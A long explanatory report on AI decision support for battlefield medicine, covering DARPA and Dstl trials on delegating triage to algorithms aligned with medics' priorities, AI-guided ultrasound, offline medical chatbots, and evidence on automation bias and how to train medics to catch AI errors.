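Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme study when a person would let an algorithm make a difficult triage decision, rather than just give the medic a label to consider. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust for this purpose as the willingness to delegate such a decision. He says AI researchers often base trust on technical performance, such as the error rate, but this programme focuses on human characteristics that developers could build into an algorithm, such as values and risk tolerance.

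The main idea is that medics will trust an algorithm more if it makes the choices they would make. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested this with four priorities:

- **Merit focus:** how far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far a person favours patients connected to their own military unit.
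- **Personal safety:** how far a person puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage.
- **Search or stay:** how far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analyzed data from 64 of them. Of the 75 recruits, 52 were combat medics, and most of the rest were emergency medical technicians, nurses and physician assistants. This is one of the few studies in the field whose participants were mainly medics, but it measured their trust, not their ability to catch errors.

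Each participant first answered triage dilemmas that revealed their priorities. The researchers then selected algorithm settings that matched those priorities closely or poorly. Participants read the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a misaligned one and an untuned baseline, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. They didn't know the settings, so they had to judge each algorithm by its choices.

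The more closely an algorithm's choices resembled a participant's own, the more the participant trusted it. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched one priority and 0.23 when they matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak, with similarity accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

The results for delegation look much stronger. Participants who had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time. A small preference can produce such a lopsided result if most people share it. Participants also couldn't choose to keep the decision themselves, so the 85% measures which algorithm medics preferred, not how many would have delegated at all.

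McVay and colleagues also put people in a virtual-reality triage scene, where their earlier answers to the dilemmas predicted choices such as whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This suggests that the dilemmas measure something real about how medics behave. The experiment didn't test what medics do when an algorithm is wrong.

### The British trial

British military medics took part in a related trial in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran it using DARPA's equipment and methods, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, reports that the participants included members of 16 Medical Regiment.

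The researchers measured the participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They tested merit and affiliation, as in the US study, and the quality and length of life a patient might have afterwards. The participants then reviewed decisions that seemed to come from a lead medic and judged whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate to them. An AI had produced the decisions, either in line with the participant's own priorities or against them, and the researchers revealed this only after the exercise.

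Hiding the AI prevents participants' distrust of software, or their admiration for it, from affecting their responses. But the trial then measures trust in an apparent human colleague. A medic may assume that a colleague who makes familiar choices also has medical training, common sense and a reason to be careful, but might not assume this about a tablet. Dstl's account gives no results, so it isn't known whether similarity had the same effect as in the US study.

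### Why trust isn't detection

Researchers can measure how often people catch an algorithm's errors only if some of its outputs are wrong by a reference standard. Both delegation studies deliberately used dilemmas that have no such standard. Dstl describes scenarios with no "correct" answer, and McVay and colleagues describe decisions with several right answers. If two soldiers have the same wound and the algorithm treats the one from the participant's own unit first, the participant can agree or disagree with that choice but has no medical error to catch.

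Delegating also differs from checking an output, because a medic who delegates has already decided that there is no need to look for evidence against it. High trust may lead to fewer checks, and it is useful only if the algorithm is reliable.

An algorithm can apply the same triage rule as a medic and still rank a casualty wrongly because its sensors missed an injury's severity. Suppose the rule is to treat the most severe bleeding first, but a man's blood has soaked into the ground beneath him, out of the camera's view. The algorithm ranks him too low. A medic who trusts the algorithm because its earlier choices seemed sensible still doesn't know how well its cameras detect blood.

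Similarity may even make some errors harder to catch. If a medic tends to stay too long with the first casualty, for example, an algorithm tuned to that medic will also recommend staying, and the medic will find the advice sensible while other people bleed out of sight. A misaligned algorithm that recommended moving on would seem less trustworthy but might do more good. This resembles the problem with shared sensors, except that here the medic and the algorithm share a habit.

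The programme's supporters have a reasonable reply to part of this, because some triage decisions have no single correct answer and an error rate can't settle them. If an algorithm has to make such a decision, it seems better for it to follow an experienced medic's priorities than the accidental preferences of a language model. McVay and colleagues suggest using an aligned algorithm as an emergency back-up or to extend what a small medical team can do. Without the algorithm, a decision may not be made at all when nobody is free to make it.

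That argument supports alignment for choices between acceptable options. Before a unit delegates anything, it also needs to know how often the algorithm gets the facts wrong and whether anyone would notice. Researchers could study alignment and error detection together by giving aligned and misaligned algorithms the same few factual errors, such as a missed amputation. If medics caught fewer errors from the aligned version, their greater trust in it would be a safety problem.

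### Priorities that the Geneva Convention rules out

Some of the tested priorities conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including those of the enemy. It forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion, political opinions and similar criteria. It allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons, so a medic must treat an enemy soldier with a severed artery before a friend with a broken wrist.

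| Priority | Study | How it compares with Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | US and UK | Belonging to the medic's unit isn't a medical reason |
| Merit | US and UK | Responsibility for the attack isn't a medical reason |
| Quality and length of life afterwards | UK | Less clear. The chance of surviving is a medical question, but having more years to live doesn't make a wound more urgent |
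| Personal safety | US | Concerns the risk to the medic and doesn't by itself rank one casualty above another |
| Search or stay | US | Concerns how to divide time between known casualties and people nobody has found yet |

Researchers can measure a preference without approving of it. Dstl says there are no current methods for measuring human decision-making, and that researchers need them to find out whether AI can match it. It also argues that greater confidence in delegating could let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly. Turek wants a numerical score for how closely an algorithm matches a person, as a basis for appropriate trust. These reasons apply to measuring priorities in general and don't explain why affiliation was chosen. One plausible explanation is that researchers need questions on which medics differ, and loyalty to one's own unit is likely to divide them.

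The scenarios also reduce the conflict, because all the injuries in Dstl's description of the affiliation question are comparable, so the medic isn't passing over a more urgent casualty. Article 12 gives no rule for choosing between two equally urgent people, but it doesn't make unit membership an acceptable reason either. A neutral rule, such as treating the nearest person first, would avoid the need to consider membership.

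The problem becomes serious if developers carry such a preference from an experiment into a working tool. A medic who favours comrades in a hurried moment affects one or two people, but an algorithm built with the same preference could apply it to every casualty in the queue, including those whose injuries look comparable on camera but are not. The medic whose preferences it copies is also the least likely to object, because the order will look right to them.

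Developers could prevent this by letting a medic's profile influence choices such as when to search for more casualties, while keeping affiliation and merit out of the casualty ranking. They could test this by giving the software the same casualty twice, once in the uniform of the medic's side and once in the enemy's. If the casualty's place in the queue changes, the software has failed, even if the medic trusts it.

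## Ultrasound and chatbots in the hands of people who are not experts

A medic beside a casualty can usually check at least part of an AI tool's output, such as whether the wound is on the left leg. But some tools supply a skill that nobody at the scene has, such as reading an ultrasound scan or recalling every step of the guidelines. The people who benefit most from these tools lack the skill they would need to tell when the output is wrong.

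This situation is common in the war in Ukraine, because drones threaten evacuation vehicles. Douglas Davis, a radiologist who often volunteers there, told Small Wars Journal (2025) that tourniquets left on during delayed evacuation were the main reason many of the wounded lost limbs. If nobody answers the radio, soldiers with only basic training can correctly follow the TCCC rule of leaving an old tourniquet in place, and the patient may still lose the leg.

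### How AI helps with an ultrasound scan

In a trauma scan, the user moves a probe over the chest and abdomen to look for blood and for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall. Blood in the abdomen usually shows up as a dark area between the organs. A healthy lung produces a bright line that shimmers as the person breathes, and this shimmer is called lung sliding. If the user sees it, the lung has not collapsed at that spot. If it is absent, the lung may have collapsed, but there are other possible causes, such as the casualty not breathing.

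Some AI software guides the user in moving and tilting the ultrasound probe, and may record the image automatically once it is good enough. Other software then interprets the image. A novice may not notice when either fails, because a badly aimed probe can produce an image that looks convincing to someone who has seen few others.

The evidence for AI guidance is encouraging. AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users* describes a study of 176 patients in which non-experts trained on the software used it to scan the lungs. Five specialists who didn't know who had made the scans judged 98.3% of the non-experts' images good enough for diagnosis, not significantly different from the experts' result. The patients' average age was 63, so the study is weak evidence about young soldiers with fresh chest wounds. *Artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound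 for combat casualty care* describes a project that applies AI guidance to the full trauma scan.

Software that interprets ultrasound images has a more mixed record. Hernandez Torres, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Deployment of Ultrasound Image Interpretation AI Models for Emergency Medicine Triage*, ran models for collapsed lung, blood in the chest and abdominal bleeding on live pigs. In patients with a suspected collapsed lung, Clausdorff Fiedler (2024), in *In Patients With Suspected Pneumothorax, What Is the Real-Time Diagnostic Accuracy of*, found that software caught about 92% of cases of absent lung sliding (high sensitivity) but raised a false alarm in about one in five of the others (moderate specificity). *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Lung Ultrasound for Pneumothorax* links some of these false alarms to poor images, which a novice working in the dark is likely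 to produce.

### Five corpsmen, fifty clips and one wrong reading

The most relevant experiment is *AI-Assisted Lung Sliding Detection in Point-of-Care Ultrasound by Marine Corps Corpsmen* (Côté, Prager and colleagues, 2026), which tested five corpsmen, the US Navy medics who serve with Marines. After a five-minute lesson, they judged whether lung sliding was present in 50 recorded clips. Each corpsman saw the clips once with the software's answer and once without it, at least two hours apart and in random order. The sessions took place during a field exercise, with the corpsmen in full tactical gear, glare on the screen and drills going on around them. Three intensive care physicians had agreed on the correct answers.

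| | Corpsmen alone | Corpsmen with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (clips without lung sliding correctly identified) | 63% | 90% | 100% |
| Specificity (clips with lung sliding correctly identified) | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 88% | 98% |

The software helped the corpsmen a great deal, but it was more accurate on its own. Its 98% accuracy means it misread one clip. With its help, the corpsmen still gave about 30 wrong answers in 250 readings, and that clip can explain at most five of them. In the other 25 or so, a corpsman had the right answer on the screen and rejected it. This is a false override rate of about 10%, and every false override was an error because there were only two possible answers. Some of these errors were dangerous, because the corpsmen missed one in ten of the clips without lung sliding, all of which the software had identified.

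We don't know how often the corpsmen caught the software's errors. The software made only one, and Côté and colleagues don't report how the five corpsmen responded to it. The researchers also didn't plant any wrong readings.

On these 50 clips, corpsmen would have done best by always accepting the software's answer. But the same software had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 88% on 786 clips from other sites, and live scanning adds errors that recorded clips leave out. A corpsman who learned to trust the software on the easier clips would trust it too much in the field. The study was also small, and several of the researchers have ties to Deep Breathe, which makes the software.

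As part of a study in Vietnam, *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit* (Phung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), 14 non-expert clinicians scanned seven patients with severe dengue. The software checked for five lung patterns but not for a collapsed lung. Judged against an expert's reading, accuracy was 93.4% with the software and 68.1% without it. The median time to interpret a clip fell from 12.1 to 5.0 seconds with the software.

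In an earlier stage of the same study, 57 clinicians interpreted recorded clips. With the software, their overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 82.9%, but for one pattern it fell from 63% to 59%. This may be because the display often showed that pattern and a similar one together, and the clinician had to choose between them, which is hard for someone using the software because they can't tell the two apart. Phung and colleagues didn't report how often clinicians rejected wrong readings either. Even with the software, ten of the 14 clinicians who scanned patients wanted an expert to check their interpretation afterwards.

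Training medics in ultrasound is an alternative to giving them AI. *Salvage the Survivable*, a 2026 conference presentation by Byrne, Piehl and Rayburn, describes a New Orleans ambulance service that trained more than 50 paramedics and advanced EMTs in a four-hour course. Reviewers found that their scans, done without AI, had a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 90.4%. These figures cover several kinds of scan on real patients, so they can't be compared directly with the corpsmen's. Still, a few hours of teaching may achieve much of what the software does, at least until the skill fades, and it also leaves medics better able to question the software's readings. The US Army's field ultrasound course for clinicians takes 26 hours, according to DVIDS's *CRDAMC trains clinicians in advanced ultrasound to boost readiness, patient care* (2026).

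### The Marine Corps buys ahead of the evidence

The US Marine Corps is buying portable ultrasound without waiting for larger studies. In March 2026, corpsmen tried handheld ultrasound devices on a simulated patient during a mass-casualty drill in Norway (Bartman (2026), in *U.S. Navy Use Next-Generation Technology During Simulated Mass-Casualty Training in the Arctic*). By October the Corps was speeding up its purchase of a portable "smart" ultrasound and a blood refrigerator (Seck (2026), in *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield*). Myers (2026), in *Marines fielding new tech for prolonged medical care on the battlefield*, adds mobile power generation to the list and explains that the equipment should keep troops alive beyond the "golden hour", the period in which Western armies have aimed to get the wounded to surgery.

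The combination makes medical sense, because a scan that shows internal bleeding is more useful to a corpsman who has blood to give. It also makes a wrong reading more harmful, because blood is scarce near the front and a unit given to a casualty who isn't bleeding may be unavailable to a later one who needs it.

### ALICE and FieldCare GPT

Chatbots cover a much wider range of problems than an ultrasound reader. Roman Kuziv, a Ukrainian trauma surgeon, led the development of ALICE, an app built on Google's Gemini language model. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026), the user photographs the wound and answers questions, and the app responds with TCCC guidance. It has one mode for medics and another for everyone else, and voice prompts for users under stress.

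Ukrainian medics are testing ALICE in the field to find out what needs improving, but 葉 gives no accuracy figures. The photograph is a weak point because it shows only the wound the user has found. The non-medic mode could be a safeguard if it withholds procedures the user has never practised. Gemini normally runs on Google's servers, so a unit would need to know what ALICE can do without a connection.

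Developers at the University of Pittsburgh designed FieldCare GPT to work offline. It runs on a powerful laptop and draws on 29 military medical texts, including the TCCC guidelines and the medic handbook of the 75th Ranger Regiment. The user types or dictates a description of the injury and gets step-by-step instructions with links to the source documents. Its software comes from a platform for custom chatbots, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt-GPT-Plus* describes as a way for institutions to keep data on their own machines. Working offline also helps on a battlefield, because an enemy can locate radios and phones by their signals.

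Tran (2026) presents the developers' first results in *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments*. Six expert referees judged answers to 14 questions on injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds. On average they found 95.2% acceptable, or 80 of 84 judgements. They criticised the wording of two answers and the order of the advice. The order can matter a lot, since a casualty may bleed to death while someone follows correct airway instructions.

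Fourteen questions are too few to show that the chatbot is safe. Even if every answer had been perfect, the true share of bad answers could plausibly be almost one in five. Tran says users want a "90% solution" and the pilot exceeded this on average. But prolonged care involves many questions. If 5% of answers are unacceptable, a soldier who asks ten questions overnight has a 40% chance of getting at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

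The developers have begun a larger study with 200 prompts. They also ran the chatbot alongside two first-aid courses for law enforcement officers in California, one of them on treating police dogs, and reported no inappropriate answers. These were informal trials on simulated casualties. The referees and course staff could judge the answers because they already knew the medicine, so the results don't show whether an ordinary soldier would notice a bad answer.

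*Conversational AI in tactical combat casualty care* (Páleník, Soták and colleagues, 2025) reports a more formal trial of a chatbot with medics, though for a narrow task. The medics set a ventilator in simulated combat cases with and without GPT-4o, the language model that the Kenyan clinics used. Each medic worked through ten scenarios, five of them with the chatbot, and earned two points for excellent settings, one for acceptable and none for failing, according to the trial registration on Syfrah (2025). Accuracy was 79.7% higher with the chatbot than without it, and less experienced medics gained most.

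The largest gain, 164.2%, was in the volume of air per breath, which depends on a calculation that is easy to get wrong. The right volume depends on the patient's height, because heavier people don't have larger lungs. A standard formula for men gives an ideal weight of 50 kg plus 0.91 kg for every centimetre above 152.4. A man 180 cm tall has an ideal weight of about 75 kg and, at 6 ml per kilogram, needs about 450 ml per breath. If he weighs 100 kg and a medic uses that figure instead, he will get 600 ml. This calculation is a good task for a chatbot, and a medic can check the answer with a small table. The trial measured only settings and the medics' opinions of the AI, so it doesn't show how they would have handled bad advice.

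Another chatbot shows that people in conflict zones will use such tools. *TacMed*, described in *Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings*, exchanged 32,000 messages with 503 users in 90 days, though use declined after an early peak. Its developers still planned to add offline use and run randomised trials. Message counts measure demand but don't show whether the advice was right or anyone followed it.

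### What a linked source lets a medic check

A link to the source makes some errors in a chatbot's answer easy to find. If FieldCare GPT recommends a drug and links to the TCCC guidelines, the medic can open the passage and compare the drug, dose and route. If the answer contains an invented dose or omits a condition, a careful reader will see the difference. The medic can also see which document the advice comes from and how old it is, which is important on an offline laptop that may hold last year's guidelines until someone updates it.

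The link can't show whether the soldier described the casualty correctly, so the chatbot may cite a real rule that doesn't apply to the casualty. The link also leads only to the passage the chatbot selected, and a more important warning may be on another page or in another of the 29 texts. The reader has to know roughly what should be there to notice that something is missing. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, even physicians usually gave up a right answer when a real passage seemed to support the chatbot's wrong one.

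Checking takes time as well. Tran gives an average response time of 48 seconds, and the user still has to read the answer and perhaps open a link. That delay is reasonable for planning the next six hours of care but far too long for a spurting artery, when a soldier should put on the tourniquet before asking the chatbot.

### Substitutes for an expert on the spot

A remote physician is the closest substitute. Medics in Ukraine's 106th Territorial Defense Brigade carry portable kits for consulting hospital doctors from the front, RBC-Ukraine reports. A physician can examine the ultrasound image, ask about the casualty and notice what the chatbot left out. But Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* that machines can detect visual patterns the human eye can't reliably see. A physician who disagrees with a reading may therefore be unable to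 settle the matter from the image, even if the image is perfect.

When the link fails, or when using it would reveal the unit's position, the soldier has to rely on the physician's written protocol. The soldier could also send a short message with the image whenever a connection briefly returns.

**A rule that limits the tool to reversible steps** needs no connection. A non-expert could follow AI advice to press on a wound, keep the casualty warm or request earlier evacuation, because someone can correct these steps later with little harm. They could not act on its advice to put a needle in the chest, remove a tourniquet that has been on for a long time or stop treatment. Byrne and colleagues propose using ultrasound in mass-casualty triage to reserve blood for casualties whose hearts are still moving. This may save lives when trained people do the scan, but a novice who aims the probe badly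 could see no movement in a beating heart, and nobody can undo the decision to withhold blood.

The rule also has to cover reassuring outputs. As in the role description earlier, the tool may raise a casualty's priority but not lower it, so a soldier would disregard "no bleeding found". The drawback is that when a casualty needs an irreversible step to survive, the soldier has to decide using the written protocol and their training, and the tool can only remind them to look for the signs.

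**Built-in checks** also work offline if they run on the device. An ultrasound tool can reject a poor image, and *AI-Enhanced POCUS in Emergency Care* describes early systems that combined a lung-sliding reader with automated quality control. A chatbot can ask when a tourniquet was applied before it advises on removing it, or reject a dose outside a fixed range. Such checks are good at catching bad images and impossible numbers but, like the Swedish ambulance tool, they can't reveal a wound the user has overlooked.

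It is harder to use software to monitor the treatment itself. *Trauma THOMPSON* (2023) describes an offline system meant to replace live expert advice by analysing video of a procedure as it happens. In unscripted footage, an early version recognised the current action 20.1% of the time and predicted the next one 11.4% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but this kind of check needs to be tested separately before anyone relies on it.

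**Review afterwards** is still possible if communications fail, as long as the device survives. The New Orleans service reviewed its paramedics' scans this way, and FieldCare GPT saves its chat history, so a physician could later read what a soldier asked and what the chatbot answered. The soldier should start a new conversation for each casualty to keep the record clear, and because the chatbot uses earlier messages when it replies. A unit that relies on such reviews should start them during exercises, so that it can find bad answers before a real casualty is involved.

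### An imperfect tool or no care

The argument for these tools is that a wounded soldier may have no surgeon to turn to, only a chatbot or a frightened friend. 葉 quotes Kuziv as saying that soldiers under stress often make mistakes when they treat themselves or each other. If the tool prevents more of these mistakes than it causes, more soldiers will die if it is withheld until it is nearly perfect.

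Suppose 20 of 100 casualties with chest injuries have no lung sliding. At the accuracy in the table, corpsmen working alone would identify about 13 of the 20 and wrongly suspect absent sliding in 24 of the other 80. With AI, they would identify 18 and wrongly suspect it in 11. They would make fewer errors of both kinds, even though they rejected many of the AI's correct readings.

Care without ultrasound can also be unreliable. Byrne and colleagues cite a study of 214 patients in which 55% of needle treatments for trapped air were based only on a judgement that breath sounds were absent. Only 30% of the treatments produced a response, and 14% led to complications. A medic who can hardly hear breath sounds beside a running engine could reasonably prefer to use a scan, even though it may be wrong.

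One objection is that "no care" is often the wrong comparison, because a soldier without a chatbot still has first-aid training, a tourniquet and perhaps a printed card with the same steps. The chatbot has to improve on those. None of the trials above compared a chatbot with a card, which is also faster, needs no battery and can't generate a made-up dose.

The tool may also change what people attempt. Côté and colleagues found that AI help nearly doubled the share of high-confidence readings, from 20% to 37%, and they suggest that this confidence could help medics act more decisively. But a confident wrong reading may lead a soldier who would have waited to put a needle into a healthy chest. A commander may also send a patrol out without a medic because it has the app, in which case the tool would contribute to the lack of medics that was the reason for using it.

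The argument that there is no alternative is therefore strongest when the casualty can't be evacuated, nobody can reach a physician, and the advice is about a reversible step. It is much weaker for an irreversible procedure, unless the casualty will clearly die without it. It gives an army no reason to stop training medics, because the corpsmen made most of their errors by rejecting correct readings, and they would have had less reason to do so if they had understood the images.

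## Training an expert to supervise AI

The corpsmen who rejected the software's correct ultrasound readings could have prepared better by learning to read the images themselves, learning when the software tends to fail, or practising how to choose under pressure between their own reading and the software's. A supervisor needs all three skills, and a course that teaches one may do little for the others.

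| What the supervisor needs | How to teach it | How to measure it | How people lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinical skill to judge independently | Courses, supervised care of patients, practice without AI | Score the medic without the tool, against a reference standard | They stop using the skill |
| Knowledge of this particular tool | Lessons on its sensors, its training data and its known faults | Ask the medic to predict when it will fail | They forget, or a software update changes the faults |
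| Practice in disagreeing under pressure | Simulations in which some outputs are wrong | Detection rate and false override rate | The tool is right for so long that they stop checking |

### Clinical skill

Medics can't recognise a wrong answer unless they have some idea of the right one. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both among students and among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students, compared with 4.8 points among all participants.

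Some medics have to supervise AI in tasks they have barely learned. According to Páleník and colleagues, many combat medics are not sufficiently trained to manage a ventilator. In their simulation, GPT-4o helped the medics, but its own settings were better than those the medics chose with its help. Medics who don't know how to calculate the volume of a breath have no sound basis for changing the chatbot's answer, so some of their changes will make it worse.

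Instructors have to test medics with the tool switched off, because a trainee who accepts every output of a tool that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without knowing any medicine. The unaided score shows whether the trainee could supervise the tool on that task.

### Knowledge of the tool, and what an AI course achieves

Medics need to know when to check a tool's output and what to look at. For example, they can be taught that the finger sensor reads badly on a cold hand, so they should count the breaths themselves. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is too general to help them do this. An instructor can test this knowledge by describing situations, such as a casualty pulled from icy water, and asking which outputs the medic would still rely on.

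Many AI literacy courses are more general. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course of this kind, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The researchers then gave 44 of these physicians six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. The physicians could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

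| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

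In the trial, physicians remained open to serious errors despite 20 hours of teaching, much of it directly relevant, and over 12 minutes per case. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse and the trial didn't include any. An ambulance service may satisfy a legal training duty with such a course, but it shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence that a paramedic will catch a wrong output.

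A lecture followed by one practice case also has limits. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) taught 185 second-year medical students about the capabilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the lecture from that of the chatbot. Still, the results are a good reason not to measure training by asking people how well they handled the AI.

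Changing the display may help where a course hasn't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

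The warning light had an advantage over the course because it appeared at the moment of the decision, while physicians had to remember what the course taught. But three extra models need computing power or a connection, and they have no view of the casualty.

### Practice in disagreeing

The best direct evidence for training with planted errors comes from engineering students operating a simulated spacecraft. The evidence is old and not from medicine, but the experimenters separated the effect of practice from the effects of skill and knowledge.

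*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment with 88 students. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find seven kinds of fault in a spacecraft's life support system by hand, and had to pass a test before continuing. The researchers then introduced software that diagnosed faults. They told all the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to always check its diagnosis before confirming it. The students therefore all had the skill to catch an error and knew that errors could occur.

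The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. It diagnosed the next five or 20 faults correctly, depending on the group, and then gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed that wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Seeing the aid fail once reduced these errors, which a warning had not done. Where the researchers compared checking times, they found no significant difference.

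The effect was narrow, however. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a 2008 experiment with 24 students on the same kind of spacecraft. For some students, the aid failed to report two of ten faults during training, and an instructor told them afterwards how many they had found. The others only received a warning that the aid could fail.

| Later failure of the aid | Students who only received a warning | Students who had met missed alarms |
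|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm: student also missed the fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm: student also missed the fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: student followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

By the second missed alarm, the warned students had nearly caught up, because they too had now seen the aid fail. In field medicine, that first failure would involve a real casualty, so it is better for medics to first see the aid fail in an exercise.

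Practice with missed alarms did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues mention, students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't monitor the system more closely when it raised no alarm. A medic who has only practised rejecting wrong treatment suggestions may therefore still trust a tablet that shows no alarm, so training has to include each kind of failure the tool can produce.

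These experiments seem to contradict the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The results are compatible if training can reduce the bias without removing it, and two students did still follow the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. Both experiments tested people soon after the failure, so they don't show whether the benefit would last until a deployment six months later.

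There are signs that the effect of an early failure might not last. In the groups that Reichenbach's team followed for two hours, participants who saw the aid fail early lost trust in it. Their trust recovered over the next ten or so correct diagnoses, although never to the level of the other group. They still checked more thoroughly throughout the session.

Trainees also need to learn the right answer soon after they decide. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were told the correct answers took only a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in realistic settings. Medics seldom hear what happened to their patients, but an instructor can give trainees the correct answer within minutes.

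### Scoring suspicion and judgement separately

An instructor who counts only caught errors will reward trainees for rejecting everything the AI suggests, including its correct advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring correct advice was more common and more consequential than following wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. This figure combines caught errors with mistaken overrides. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%. They therefore caught about 39% of the AI's errors but also overrode about 28% of its correct advice, so about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

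The experiment also compared different displays. With one, participants overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of correct advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. Participants caught more errors with the first display, but they also rejected more correct advice. The display hardly changed how well they told wrong advice from correct advice, since the gap between the two rates was about 12 points with the first display and 13 with the second.

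The same comparison can be used to evaluate a course. Suppose medics detect 40% of wrong outputs before training and 60% after it. If their false override rate stays at 10%, they have learned to recognise errors, but if it rises from 10% to 30%, they have mainly become more suspicious. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adds that studies often ignore task difficulty. An instructor should therefore use equally difficult casualties before and after the course, because medics will seem to have improved if the second exercise is easier.

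### Skills that fade between courses

Kim and colleagues note that combat lifesaving skills can decline after initial training. Army medics renew their TCCC certificate only every 24 months, and combat lifesavers every 12, so a certificate can still be valid after its holder's skills have declined. If a rarely used skill lasted six months, a medic would be below the standard for 18 of every 24 months.

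Skills probably decline at different rates, since medics who handle tourniquets in every exercise may use an ultrasound probe only once a year. A unit can measure the decline by testing different groups of medics at three, six and 12 months, without notice or time to practise. It should test unaided skill and error detection separately, because a medic may remember how to pack a wound but have lost the habit of questioning the AI's output.

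### Whether relying on AI weakens unaided skill

Medics who use AI every day may also lose skill because the software does part of their work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician searches the large bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study from Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that physicians did without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that the physicians' unaided detection fell after the exposure.

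This comparison is relevant to field medicine because it measures how people perform once the AI is gone. But it wasn't a randomised trial, so patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find, or staff may have been busier. Even if AI caused the decline, the physicians may have got into the habit of searching less carefully rather than lost the skill. A few reminders might correct the habit, but a lost skill would need retraining.

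Experiments with other kinds of automation have had similar results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had used the most highly automated aid had problems when they returned to manual work. These problems appeared during an experiment, so the effect doesn't require years of use.

The evidence from Kenya is more encouraging. Korom and colleagues also measured the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised a red alert, before the clinician had seen any of its advice on that patient. This share fell over time among clinicians with the tool, so they were learning to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. However, they still expected it to check their work, and the researchers did not test how they performed once it was taken away.

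The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference. AI Consult displayed its comments after clinicians had made a decision, so they got feedback on their own judgement. Colonoscopy software marks possible polyps during the search, so physicians get less practice at finding them. If this explanation is right, medics would keep their triage skills better by entering a category before seeing the tablet's than by having the tablet fill it in.

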